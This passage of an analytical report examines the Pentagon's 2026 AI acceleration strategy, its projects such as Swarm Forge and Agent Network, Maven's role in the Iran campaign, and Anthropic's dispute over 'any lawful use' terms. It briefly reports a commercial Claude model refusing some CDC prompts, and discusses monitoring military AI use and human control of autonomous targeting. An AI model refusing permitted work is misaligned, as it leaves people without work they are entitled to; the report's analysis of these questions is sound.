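The department has wanted for years to adopt AI faster. Its 2018 strategy, from Trump's first term, gave the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the job of spreading AI across the armed services. The 2023 strategy, under President Biden, also emphasized speed and set "decision advantage" as its goal. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts Hegseth's memo as the third AI acceleration strategy in four years.

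Some of the orders also repeat earlier ones. In May 2021, the department told its components to build data catalogs, and almost five years later Hegseth told them to do it again. The repetition suggests that the earlier order lacked force, which Hegseth is trying to fix by adding deadlines and penalties.

The bigger change is how Hegseth treats caution. The 2018 strategy named leadership in "military ethics and AI safety" as one of its main lines of effort, and the 2023 strategy put "responsible AI" at the top of a pyramid with good data at its base. Both treated safety work as part of adopting AI well. Hegseth lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and says outright that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

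Hegseth also redefines "responsible AI". In 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI. One was that AI should be "equitable", meaning that staff should try to minimize unintended bias. Hegseth said that "the days of equitable AI" were over and that responsible AI now means truthful systems that the department uses securely and lawfully. In the memo, he orders the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to put "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts.

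Commercial models also have a much larger role. In 2018, no company sold a chatbot that could draft a staff paper. By 2026 the department could buy several, so Hegseth could set a target measured in days for work that earlier strategies would have treated as a development program.

### The deadlines

Hegseth set most of his deadlines as a number of days after 9 January. The table gives the dates and what the public record shows about each deadline.

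| Deadline | What had to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | Each military department, command and agency chooses at least three follow-on projects | Some under way by May; no list |
| 8 February | Components send their data catalogs to the CDAO | Unclear |
| 8 February | Each service chief and combatant commander appoints an AI integration lead | Unclear |
| 10 March | Components submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff | Unclear |
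| 9 April | The CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Unclear |
| 8 July | The department puts "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts | The May agreements have similar wording; compliance elsewhere unclear |
| 9 July | Military users give the first demonstrations of the seven projects | Partial evidence for two projects |

The department may have met a deadline marked "unclear," since much of this work is internal and officials have little reason to announce that a data catalog arrived on time. Stanley told Congress in May that "additional fast-follow efforts" were under way, but his written statement does not mention the catalogs, the integration leads, the hiring plans or the benchmarks.

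Hegseth also said in his speech that the CDAO would define measures of deployment speed within 30 days, by 11 February. Figures on those measures would be the most direct test of whether the strategy is making the department faster, but Stanley's statement does not include them. It does say that the CDAO can award some flexible contracts for new technology in "as little as 45 days", where it once took years. At the hearing that day, Stanley said "as little as six days", according to Rev. Both figures describe the fastest case, so they don't show how long an award typically takes.

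### Progress on the projects

The projects faced their first test at the six-month deadline of 9 July. Hegseth required a "transition partner", the military organization that would take over the tool, to demonstrate each prototype by then. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) also places these first demonstrations in July. No public record found up to early December 2026 shows whether all seven took place.

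#### Swarm Forge

Swarm Forge has the clearest public record. In its solicitation, the CDAO admitted that the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots. It planned quarterly contests, called Crucibles, and hoped they would produce drone packages that units could start using within 90 days.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that each swarm in the June contest had to fly at least four drones at once. The CDAO wanted the swarms to combine products from different companies, find and attack targets with little help from an operator, and keep working without GPS. They would remain under "meaningful human command". According to Tradewinds, the CDAO's contracting site, the drones also had to cope with poor or missing communications. DefenseScoop noted that the solicitation did not explicitly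 explain how the project would produce the missing doctrine.

*DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the CDAO chose 25 of 133 company proposals for the contest at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 22–26 June. Some companies would demonstrate their systems, others would only observe, and all would get contracts to continue. Special operations forces helped organize the event, so military users were closely involved. Both accounts date from before the contest, so they describe the CDAO's plans, not how well the swarms performed.

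By August, the software company Gambit had one of the first prototype agreements under Swarm Forge, to help different kinds of drones work as one force. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Gambit Secures Defense Agreement to Advance Autonomous Swarm Coordination Control* (2026) names Army special operations as a partner. Gambit was not among the 25 companies in June, so it probably joined the project by another route. Going from a solicitation in March to prototype agreements by August is quick for the Pentagon, but these agreements don't deliver swarms to units or show that the CDAO met its 90-day goal.

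#### Agent Network

MeriTalk reported that the department announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. The CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems for important developments and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds".

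The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and commanders stay in charge of every decision. The project builds on Palantir's command-and-control software and technology from Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents. Mapes told Federal News Network that the aim was to put agents inside systems such as Maven, so users may see Agent Network as new functions in familiar software rather than a separate product.

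Stanley told Congress on 14 May that all seven projects had launched, but in June *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) described Agent Network as a "new" project. It is unclear what "launch" meant. Stanley may have meant that teams had started work, while the June announcement was about a system ready to show.

In the release, Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". But the release also describes planned testing and evaluation "throughout development and fielding", so the system was still in development. It doesn't report a demonstration by any of the three commands or how often the agents' options were correct. The announcement shows that the project was on schedule, but it is weak evidence that the project met Hegseth's test.

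#### The other projects

Ender's Foundry will take longer. In May, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for high-risk research, asked for bids on a program called DISCORD, which implements part of the project. According to FedOps, DISCORD's software would search for many different winning strategies rather than a single best one, so that commanders have more choices and enemies find it harder to predict what they will do. The program will last 24 months, so its main results cannot arrive before 2028. A smaller simulation could still have been ready for July.

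The two intelligence projects are the least visible, perhaps because much of their work is classified. In his May statement, Stanley said both were removing barriers between data held under Title 10 of US law, which covers the armed forces, and Title 50, which covers intelligence work among other things. He gave no results for either project. Open Arsenal's promise of weapons "in hours" is the boldest in the memo. Software for an existing drone might change that quickly, but a new physical weapon would still need to be built and tested.

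The CDAO also backed a four-day hackathon with the Navy, planned for June in San Diego, where military staff and companies were to build working software to support projects such as Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. The announcement predates the event, so it does not show what the teams built or whether anyone used it.

The closest measure of progress on Enterprise Agents is the number of agents that staff have built, but that number is uncertain. Stanley's written statement for a 14 May hearing put the total at more than 60,000, while Michael told the hearing that users had built 100,000, according to Rev. The two officials may have used counts from different dates or defined an agent differently. Neither number shows whether the department has written the playbook that Hegseth asked for.

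In September 2026, the CDAO's website still listed all seven projects and said that Mapes oversaw their execution. It named directors for Maven and for the War Data Platform, the department's main data system, as well as deputies for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise work. Each of the seven projects may have a single accountable leader, as Hegseth ordered, but the site did not name one for any of them.

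## Cameron Stanley's case for decision superiority

Hegseth orders the department to move fast, but his memo contains little military evidence that speed wins. Cameron Stanley, whose office runs much of the program, made the fuller argument in written testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 and in speeches and interviews through the year. He claims that AI is useful when engineers build it around the way people make decisions under pressure. He argues that seven years of Project Maven showed this and that the war with Iran has now confirmed it.

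Stanley ran the project from 2021 to 2022, according to his official biography, CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*. He knows it from the inside, but he is also judging a program he once led.

### What decision superiority means

Decision superiority means making good decisions and acting on them faster than an opponent can. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stays in one place for half an hour. If a headquarters needs 40 minutes to identify it, approve a strike and assign an aircraft, the launcher will be gone, but if it needs only ten, the commander can choose whether to strike before the launcher moves. The headquarters also has to identify the target correctly, because speed is of no use if the supposed launcher is a fuel truck.

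The idea of decision superiority is at least 25 years old. In 2000 the US military published *Joint Vision 2020*, a plan for its future forces that depended on "realizing the potential of the information revolution". According to IRSEM (2025), the French military's strategic research institute, the reasoning is that better information gives commanders a better understanding of the situation, which they use to make the decision that matters. The abstract of a military monograph on the concept, reproduced in an AbeBooks listing, summarizes it as "making better decisions faster" than any adversary.

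Later officers applied the idea to newer technology. According to The Strategy Bridge's *How Relevant Is the Speed of Relevance*, General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that cyber, space and missile technology had made war faster, and called for decisions at the "speed of relevance". The Sixteenth Air Force article *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* then added AI, which would analyze a shared picture of the battlefield and offer leaders its conclusions.

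Stanley spoke at Palantir's AIPCon conference on 13 March 2026, and DVIDS's *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026) is the military's own record of the talk. In the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he describes a series of "offsets", technologies that make up for an enemy's greater numbers. Nuclear weapons were the first, and stealth and precision-guided weapons were the second. He says that in 2016 Ash Carter, then defense secretary, thought the third would be decision advantage, or in Stanley's words, "better decisions faster than your adversary". *Joint Vision 2020* had set much the same goal 16 years earlier, so the new part was the bet that AI could achieve it.

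Officials use "decision superiority" and "decision advantage" almost interchangeably. The U.S. Department of War used "decision superiority" in its May release on the classified agreements, but the release does not quote Stanley. His testimony that month and his biography both use "decision advantage". But at the SCSP AI+Expo, a technology conference also held in May, he said that people working with machines would "assure decision superiority on the battlefield", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026).

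In November, when his office became the Super Intelligence Office, Stanley promised "decisive military superiority across every domain", as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. That is a much larger claim than decision superiority, because a military can decide faster than its enemy and still lose if it runs out of missiles.

### The hypothesis that Maven rejected

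Maven's founders believed getting AI to the troops would be enough. Stanley told the AIPCon audience that the team's drone-video models were among the best possible but "just solved the problem of one individual in the entire chain".

The team saw the rest of the chain during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise it ran with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The operations center was full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. A model could spot a vehicle almost at once, but people then had to move that detection between systems by hand.

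If a process has ten steps of ten minutes each and AI eliminates one, the process still takes 90 minutes. To cut it to ten minutes, the team has to change nearly every step.

Stanley now tells developers to begin with the decision. He has nine questions for them, which Flecto lists:

1. What is the decision?
2. How do people make it today?
3. Which part of the process will the tool speed up?
4. What data does the decision require?
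5. How will the data arrive?
6. How will the user work with it?
7. How much human input will the tool remove?
8. How will the team measure success?
9. What is the plan for improving it?

These are sensible questions, and the first two would rule out many pointless AI projects. But the seventh counts less human input as a gain, and none covers what happens if the decision is wrong. A careful team could include errors in its measure of success, but the list doesn't require it.

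Stanley also wants the technology and the users' procedures to change together. A tool that arrives before a headquarters has reorganized its work may go unused, and a new procedure won't help if its software is a year away.

In another speech that March, Stanley said that his team aims for about 80 percent success at first and then improves a tool with its users, according to GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). This is Hegseth's "learning speed" in practice. Most good software gets made this way, and waiting for perfection would probably produce a worse tool. The approach works best when users can see the tool's failures. An analyst will notice if the model draws a box around an empty patch of road, but may never learn about a vehicle it missed.

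This work produced the Maven Smart System, which replaced eight or nine separate targeting systems. In Stanley's demonstration, a user clicks on a detected vehicle to add it to a board of possible targets, then moves it across the board's columns, which represent stages of the decision. The software then compares the available aircraft and other weapons on factors such as fuel, munitions and distance, and recommends a match. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

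### The figures from Operation Epic Fury

In his testimony, Stanley presents the campaign against Iran as proof. He credits two systems, Maven and the War Data Platform, with enabling US forces "to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" and to cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, he writes that the time needed to synchronize targeting across US Central Command's region fell "from weeks to hours".

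The two time savings cannot describe the same process. Cutting days to the same number of seconds makes a process 86,400 times faster, while cutting weeks to the same number of hours makes it 168 times faster. Synchronizing targeting probably means getting many units and intelligence teams to agree on what to strike, when and with which weapons. Stanley does not define the "timelines" that shrank to seconds.

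| Claim | What it measures | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards of 13,000 targets | Targets US forces struck | How many they could have struck without these systems |
| "From days into seconds" | "Targeting timelines" | Which steps the timelines include |
| "From weeks to hours" | Coordinating targeting across the region | How Stanley's office measured the old and new times |

The seconds almost certainly refer to one or two steps on a screen. Even in the polished AIPCon demonstration, the weapon that the software recommended needed 4 minutes and 23 seconds just to reach its target, so the whole process from detection to strike took minutes. Stanley said at AIPCon that the same steps had once taken "hours", which gives a third starting point.

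Stanley contrasts Epic Fury with Iraq and Afghanistan, where doing more meant hiring more analysts. He is probably right that software changed this, but the wars were very different. Analysts in Afghanistan were often looking for a few people among civilians. In an air war against a state, many targets are likely to be bases and other fixed sites that planners can list in advance.

At the SCSP conference he added that the strikes took place over 38 days. That averages about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock, for the humans in his "human-machine team" to review. They did not necessarily rush, because many teams can review targets at the same time.

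Stanley reported a fourfold increase in Maven's users, to more than 50,000, and an eightfold increase in "daily AI data consumption". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that monthly use rose 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones. The spokesperson also said that peak daily use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), rose 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold. Daily use reached roughly 20 billion tokens at one point.

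That averages 400,000 tokens for each of 50,000 users. Breaking Defense puts a heavy civilian user at up to 250,000 a day. Most of Maven's users were surely not typing more than someone who writes software with AI all day, so automated processes that feed reports and other data into the models probably account for much of the total. The figure shows that Maven was processing a lot of data, but it is little indication of how many decisions people made with its help. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity produced.

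Stanley told the conference that humans and machines both make mistakes and should check each other, with machines processing data quickly and people applying "operational art, context, and legal intent". He did not explicitly discuss the war's first day, when strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. If that report is right, the data was at fault, and a faster process would have led to the same mistake sooner.

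### The lessons Stanley draws

The first of six lessons in Stanley's testimony, and the one most relevant to the May agreements, is that the department should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. He writes that companies developing frontier models raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and that the department can offer them things they lack, including operational data and the chance to test systems in real conditions. In a January interview with GovConWire, he asked industry to "step up" with new solutions.

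Maven's history shows one danger of relying on companies. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and that Palantir took over much of the work. Google is now one of the eight signatories. A company's willingness to do military work can change in either direction over a few years, which supports the department's decision to sign agreements with several.

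Stanley's last job was at Amazon Web Services, another signatory, which benefits from a policy of buying from industry. There is no public sign that his old job affected the agreement, and his experience at a large cloud provider may well help him negotiate with one. Still, the case for commercial suppliers would be more persuasive coming from someone who had never worked for one.

Stanley wants engineers to work beside the units that will use their tools. His examples from US European Command include Project Koravai, a shared register of weapons, training and logistics for Ukraine, and the Sky Blue Environment, which lets the United States, NATO and the European Union work together on aid and training. A third, the Decision Advantage Environment, replaces the command's old map of operations with one built on Maven. Stanley calls it "the gold standard" for cooperation between staffs, but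 gives no measure of what it improved.

He also argues that the department's traditional large programs, called programs of record, "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed". The seven pace-setting projects are his alternative. Yet in the same statement he announces that Maven will become a program of record. The two positions may be compatible, because a system that troops depend on in war needs the steady funding and maintenance that a program of record provides. But if Stanley is right about such programs, Maven could lose some of the speed that made it successful.

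The War Data Platform grew out of Advana, a data system that had come to focus on the department's finances. Stanley is splitting the work so that Advana continues to support accounts and audits while the new platform supplies reliable data for fighting and intelligence. During Epic Fury, his teams connected new intelligence sources to Maven and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Reliable data could be the most important part of his argument, because a commander cannot use a model to find out how many missiles are left if nobody has recorded the number. In September, Stanley said the Iran war had shown the need for a clearer view of the department's munitions (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

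**Cheap weapons in large numbers.** Stanley calls firing a multimillion-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone "a losing equation". He points to Ukraine, which builds millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. Faster decisions make this problem more urgent, because a headquarters that can approve ten times as many strikes will use up its weapons ten times as fast. It will soon lose its advantage unless factories can replace the weapons.

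### Computing power and the AI Arsenal

Stanley draws his last lesson from Iran, whose drones and missiles struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He concludes that adversaries see control over "the means of AI production" as their best chance against the United States.

The AI Arsenal is the department's plan for national, regional and portable data centers. The department wants to put the national centers beside power plants that the armed services plan to build on their bases. A regional center in the Pacific might adapt models to recognize the equipment used there, while another could adapt them to the dialects in communications intercepted in the Middle East. The portable units would travel by truck, train or ship, and the smallest would fit in a backpack.

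The portable units address the Iranian threat most directly. If an enemy destroys one or cuts its link to the United States, the others can keep working. The national centers address a different problem, which is that commercial companies cannot simply train models on secret files in their ordinary data centers. These centers also complicate Stanley's first lesson, because a department that trains its own very large models is doing some of the work the lesson leaves to industry.

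Stanley says the main benefit is speed, because using industry's existing capacity avoids the usual three-to-five-year wait for new infrastructure. His testimony doesn't include a price or completion dates for the plan. He also greatly overstates the land available, referring to 640 million acres of federal land that the department owns. That is roughly the area of all federal land, most of which other agencies manage.

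Stanley worries about the shortage of computing power. In May he said his biggest fear was "really not the adversary at this point" but whether the department could keep up with demand. By September he was more worried. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes him as saying of companies putting AI into everything, "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted the department to choose the right size of model for each task. Drafting a routine memo, for example, may not need the most expensive model.

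But in March he had promised AI for "every workload", and Hegseth has told the whole workforce to use it every day. Office work and targeting run on different networks, but the department has to buy chips and electricity for both. If capacity stays short, someone will have to decide which users come first.

### Whether the Maven evidence carries over to GenAI.mil

After presenting his Epic Fury figures, Stanley treats it as settled that AI-enabled warfare works and writes that the question now is how to extend it to more than three million users. Those users are the Pentagon's whole workforce, and GenAI.mil is the platform that reaches them.

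In Stanley's scheme, GenAI.mil is for general use across the department and Maven is for combat operations. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) describes GenAI.mil as a way to reduce drudge work. Its agents write memos and review emails, though Stanley's examples also include agents that search federal law and give guidance on the law of armed conflict. This could help in war, since units that spend less time on paperwork have more time to train, but the effect of faster memos on battlefield decisions is indirect and hard to measure.

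The Epic Fury results come from Maven and the War Data Platform. Commercial language models did play a part. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven. This is reasonable evidence that such a model can be useful inside a system with good data and trained users, but much weaker evidence for the usefulness of a chatbot that millions of people open in a browser.

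Stanley's own account of Maven gives the best reason for caution. He says the project's original mistake was to assume that giving people AI would be enough. GenAI.mil gives AI to everyone and mostly leaves them to work out how to use it. More than 30,000 of its 1.2 million users, about one in 40, have been trained, according to his testimony, and no engineering team could work alongside all the others.

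Stanley's answer is that staff can build their own agents, so the people who know a task best can redesign it. He said one office had combined four sources of data into a single dashboard. If many users do this, GenAI.mil might spread Maven's method more widely than Maven's engineers could. But an agent that drafts the same memo for the same meeting leaves the old workflow in place.

Maven and GenAI.mil are becoming less distinct. Stanley said in September that Maven was spreading from intelligence into logistics, readiness and budgeting, some of which is office work. At the conference that Harper covered, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, repeated the plan to put frontier models on classified networks. Evidence from one system should therefore become more relevant to the other, though how relevant will depend on the task. A successful budget tool in Maven would be better evidence about GenAI.mil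 than Maven's use in air strikes.

### His answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown in AI development, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. On 17 September, the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not slow down despite warnings from industry and criticism in Congress, because doing so would let America's adversaries gain ground.

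A week later, Graham quoted "the Pentagon's top AI officer" (Stanley held that post) as saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone. If a rival kept improving its models and learned to use them well, American commanders could lose the advantage that Stanley says they have just gained. The argument does not cover a slowdown that China also joined, where the main question would be whether each side could check that the other was complying.

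Stanley's account of Maven also weakens the comparison with disarmament. If the largest gains came from connecting data and redesigning how people work, the department could continue to make them with the models it already has. If development of new frontier models paused, the department would keep Maven but lose the improvements that newer ones would bring. How much that matters depends on whether models or workflows now limit commanders more.

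Allies could also limit how much the United States gains from faster decisions. At a Washington summit that month, Stanley said that NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partners lacked American resources and scale, and that his office was coaching them, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). The United States often fights alongside these countries. If an operation needs an ally's approval, an American headquarters that can decide in minutes may still have to wait hours for an answer.

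## The case for limits set by suppliers

In arguing for faster decisions, Stanley assumes that commanders can use a commercial model for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not sell Claude on those terms. It thought a company may forbid some lawful military uses of a model it supplies, and the department disagreed.

The dispute began over GenAI.mil. In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing how to put Claude on the site, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the military, which could use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining rules but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

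Both bans had applied since the department first used Claude, and they had not stopped the department from clearing Anthropic for top secret work or giving it a contract.

### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the department to improve the models' reliability, but it did not accept.

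A supplier's limit on how its AI may be used resembles a crane maker's load limit. The maker has tested the product and knows how it fails, while the buyer may learn this only from an accident. The limit can also rise as the product improves. Buyers sometimes exceed such limits at their own risk, but with an autonomous weapon, much of the risk falls on civilians and troops who had no say in the decision.

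Amodei argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, this mattered less because nobody had time to read them all. A capable model could combine the scattered records into detailed profiles of millions of people without anyone breaking the law. "Lawful" would then cover something legislators never considered when they wrote the rules. Amodei also told Michael by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

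The argument is convincing about the gap in the law, but it doesn't show that a company should fill it. Congress could ban the practice, and Amodei himself notes that members of both parties oppose it. But Anthropic was not trying to stop the government from using another company's model. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is a much smaller power than making law, at least when the buyer has alternatives. In February the department had no other frontier model in classified use, so a refusal mattered more then than it would after the May agreements.

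### The Google employees' letter

A group of Google employees raised a different problem. On 27 April, while Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, they asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power". According to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), they also believed that working so closely with the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses.

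About 600 people had signed by the day the letter appeared. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* gives more than 580, while AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gives more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. These April figures seem to come from the organizers. The total probably kept growing. Fortune (2026) put it at around a thousand on 4 May, but its only source for that figure was an unnamed researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

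According to The Next Web, the employees argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on an isolated network, so the only protection against misuse would be "trust us".

They were right about the networks, where Anthropic could not monitor Claude's use either. But this is also an argument against relying on contracts, because better wording will not help much if a company cannot detect a violation. That may be why the employees asked Google to refuse the work altogether. A written ban still has some value, because officials who deliberately break it have to involve other people, any of whom could report them.

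Google went ahead with the contract, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, defended it the day after the letter appeared (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). A similar protest drove Google out of Project Maven in 2018. Since then, the company has removed the language on weapons from its AI principles. It has also closed many internal mailing lists, according to a person Fortune interviewed, who thought this made it harder for employees to organize.

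### The department's case

In his main argument, Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no such control over Anthropic. A company might also change its rules to please investors, employees or foreign customers. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a headquarters that used several models would have to keep track of several sets of company rules as well as the law.

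Limits that sound simple can also be hard to apply in a crisis. Suppose a swarm of drones attacks a base too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A defensive system that picks its own targets would meet Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, yet few people would want the base to go undefended. The commander needs to know before the attack whether he or she may use the software.

Michael said in a court declaration that this had come up in the negotiations. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. That would be unworkable during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be accurate, because a supplier may consider an offer to grant exceptions flexible even if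 a commander sees it as a veto.

Michael's other example is weaker. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, links this to media reports about Palantir and the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. But he identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation.

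An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 is better evidence that a supplier's safeguards can interfere with government work. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were deliberate. A military planner who got the same refusal would be stuck whatever the reason. However, the refusals came from the commercial model's general safeguards, whereas the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

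The department says it doesn't want to do either of the things Anthropic banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as Common Dreams quoted him. If so, the bans would restrict the department little in practice, and it objects mainly to a private company having the power to impose them.

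Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. Tapping Americans' phones without a warrant is generally illegal, but buying their location records is not, according to Amodei. Fortune (2026) noted on 27 February that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic's spokesperson told the magazine that the department's latest offer contained "legalese" that would let it ignore the safeguards at will.

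The claim that existing rules bind the department is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. The Constitution and acts of Congress restrict spying on Americans, and a defense secretary cannot rewrite them. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a department policy that a secretary can change.

### "Any lawful use" in the contracts

Hegseth's January memo gave the department until 8 July to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls such wording "highly unusual". The department was already insisting on it in February, when Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted the phrase.

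The department seems to have got what it wanted from the best-known suppliers. No public record found up to early December 2026 shows whether it also changed its many smaller AI contracts, or older contracts in which AI is only part of the product.

| Agreement | Permitted use | Stated limits | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | "All lawful purposes" | Bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions | Cloud only; OpenAI runs its own safety software; cleared staff take part |
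| Google, April | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose" | Contract not published | Contract not published |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Probably similar | Contract not published | Contract not published |
| May release, all eight companies | "Lawful operational use" | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The wording on Google comes from a report by The Information that Miller cites. The entry for xAI is an inference from the department's policy and SpaceX's place among the May signatories.

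Of the suppliers, OpenAI has published the most about its agreement for classified work, which it reached on 27 February, the day the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract has "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. The contract's two main bans cover much the same uses as Anthropic's.

The contract is less absolute than OpenAI's summary. It bars the department from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...", so it does not forbid this use where no rule requires human control. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful purposes" left "plenty of wiggle room". OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. That would be a stricter limit than "any lawful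 use", but the published clauses don't state it explicitly.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei's main example of lawful surveillance had been the use of such purchased data. Within a few days of banning Anthropic, the department had therefore accepted a written limit on something that may be legal. Because the ban is qualified by the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it still allows for Americans' data that a model collects by accident, which was Amodei's other concern.

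**OpenAI's technical safeguards.** OpenAI relies more on technology than Anthropic did. It runs safety software that can check whether the department is respecting the bans, and it does not allow its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those on a drone. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. The restriction would keep the model off the drone itself, and probably off the portable computers that Stanley wants near the front. But a model in a data center might still be able to choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon over a network. To prevent that, OpenAI depends on its software, its staff and the contract.

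This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the department's stated fear of Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails, yet the department let OpenAI keep "full discretion" over safety software that runs alongside its models. OpenAI appears to have more technical control over how the military uses its product than Anthropic ever had. The department may have cared more about the principle of lawful use, and about trust, than about who could change the software. Amodei, whose company had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

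OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply-chain risk designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. The May release does not show whether the government did so.

### What the courts decided

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

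Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of those laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

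| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: let the designation stand for the time being |
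| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |

In the April order, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic, however, told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

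#### The California ruling

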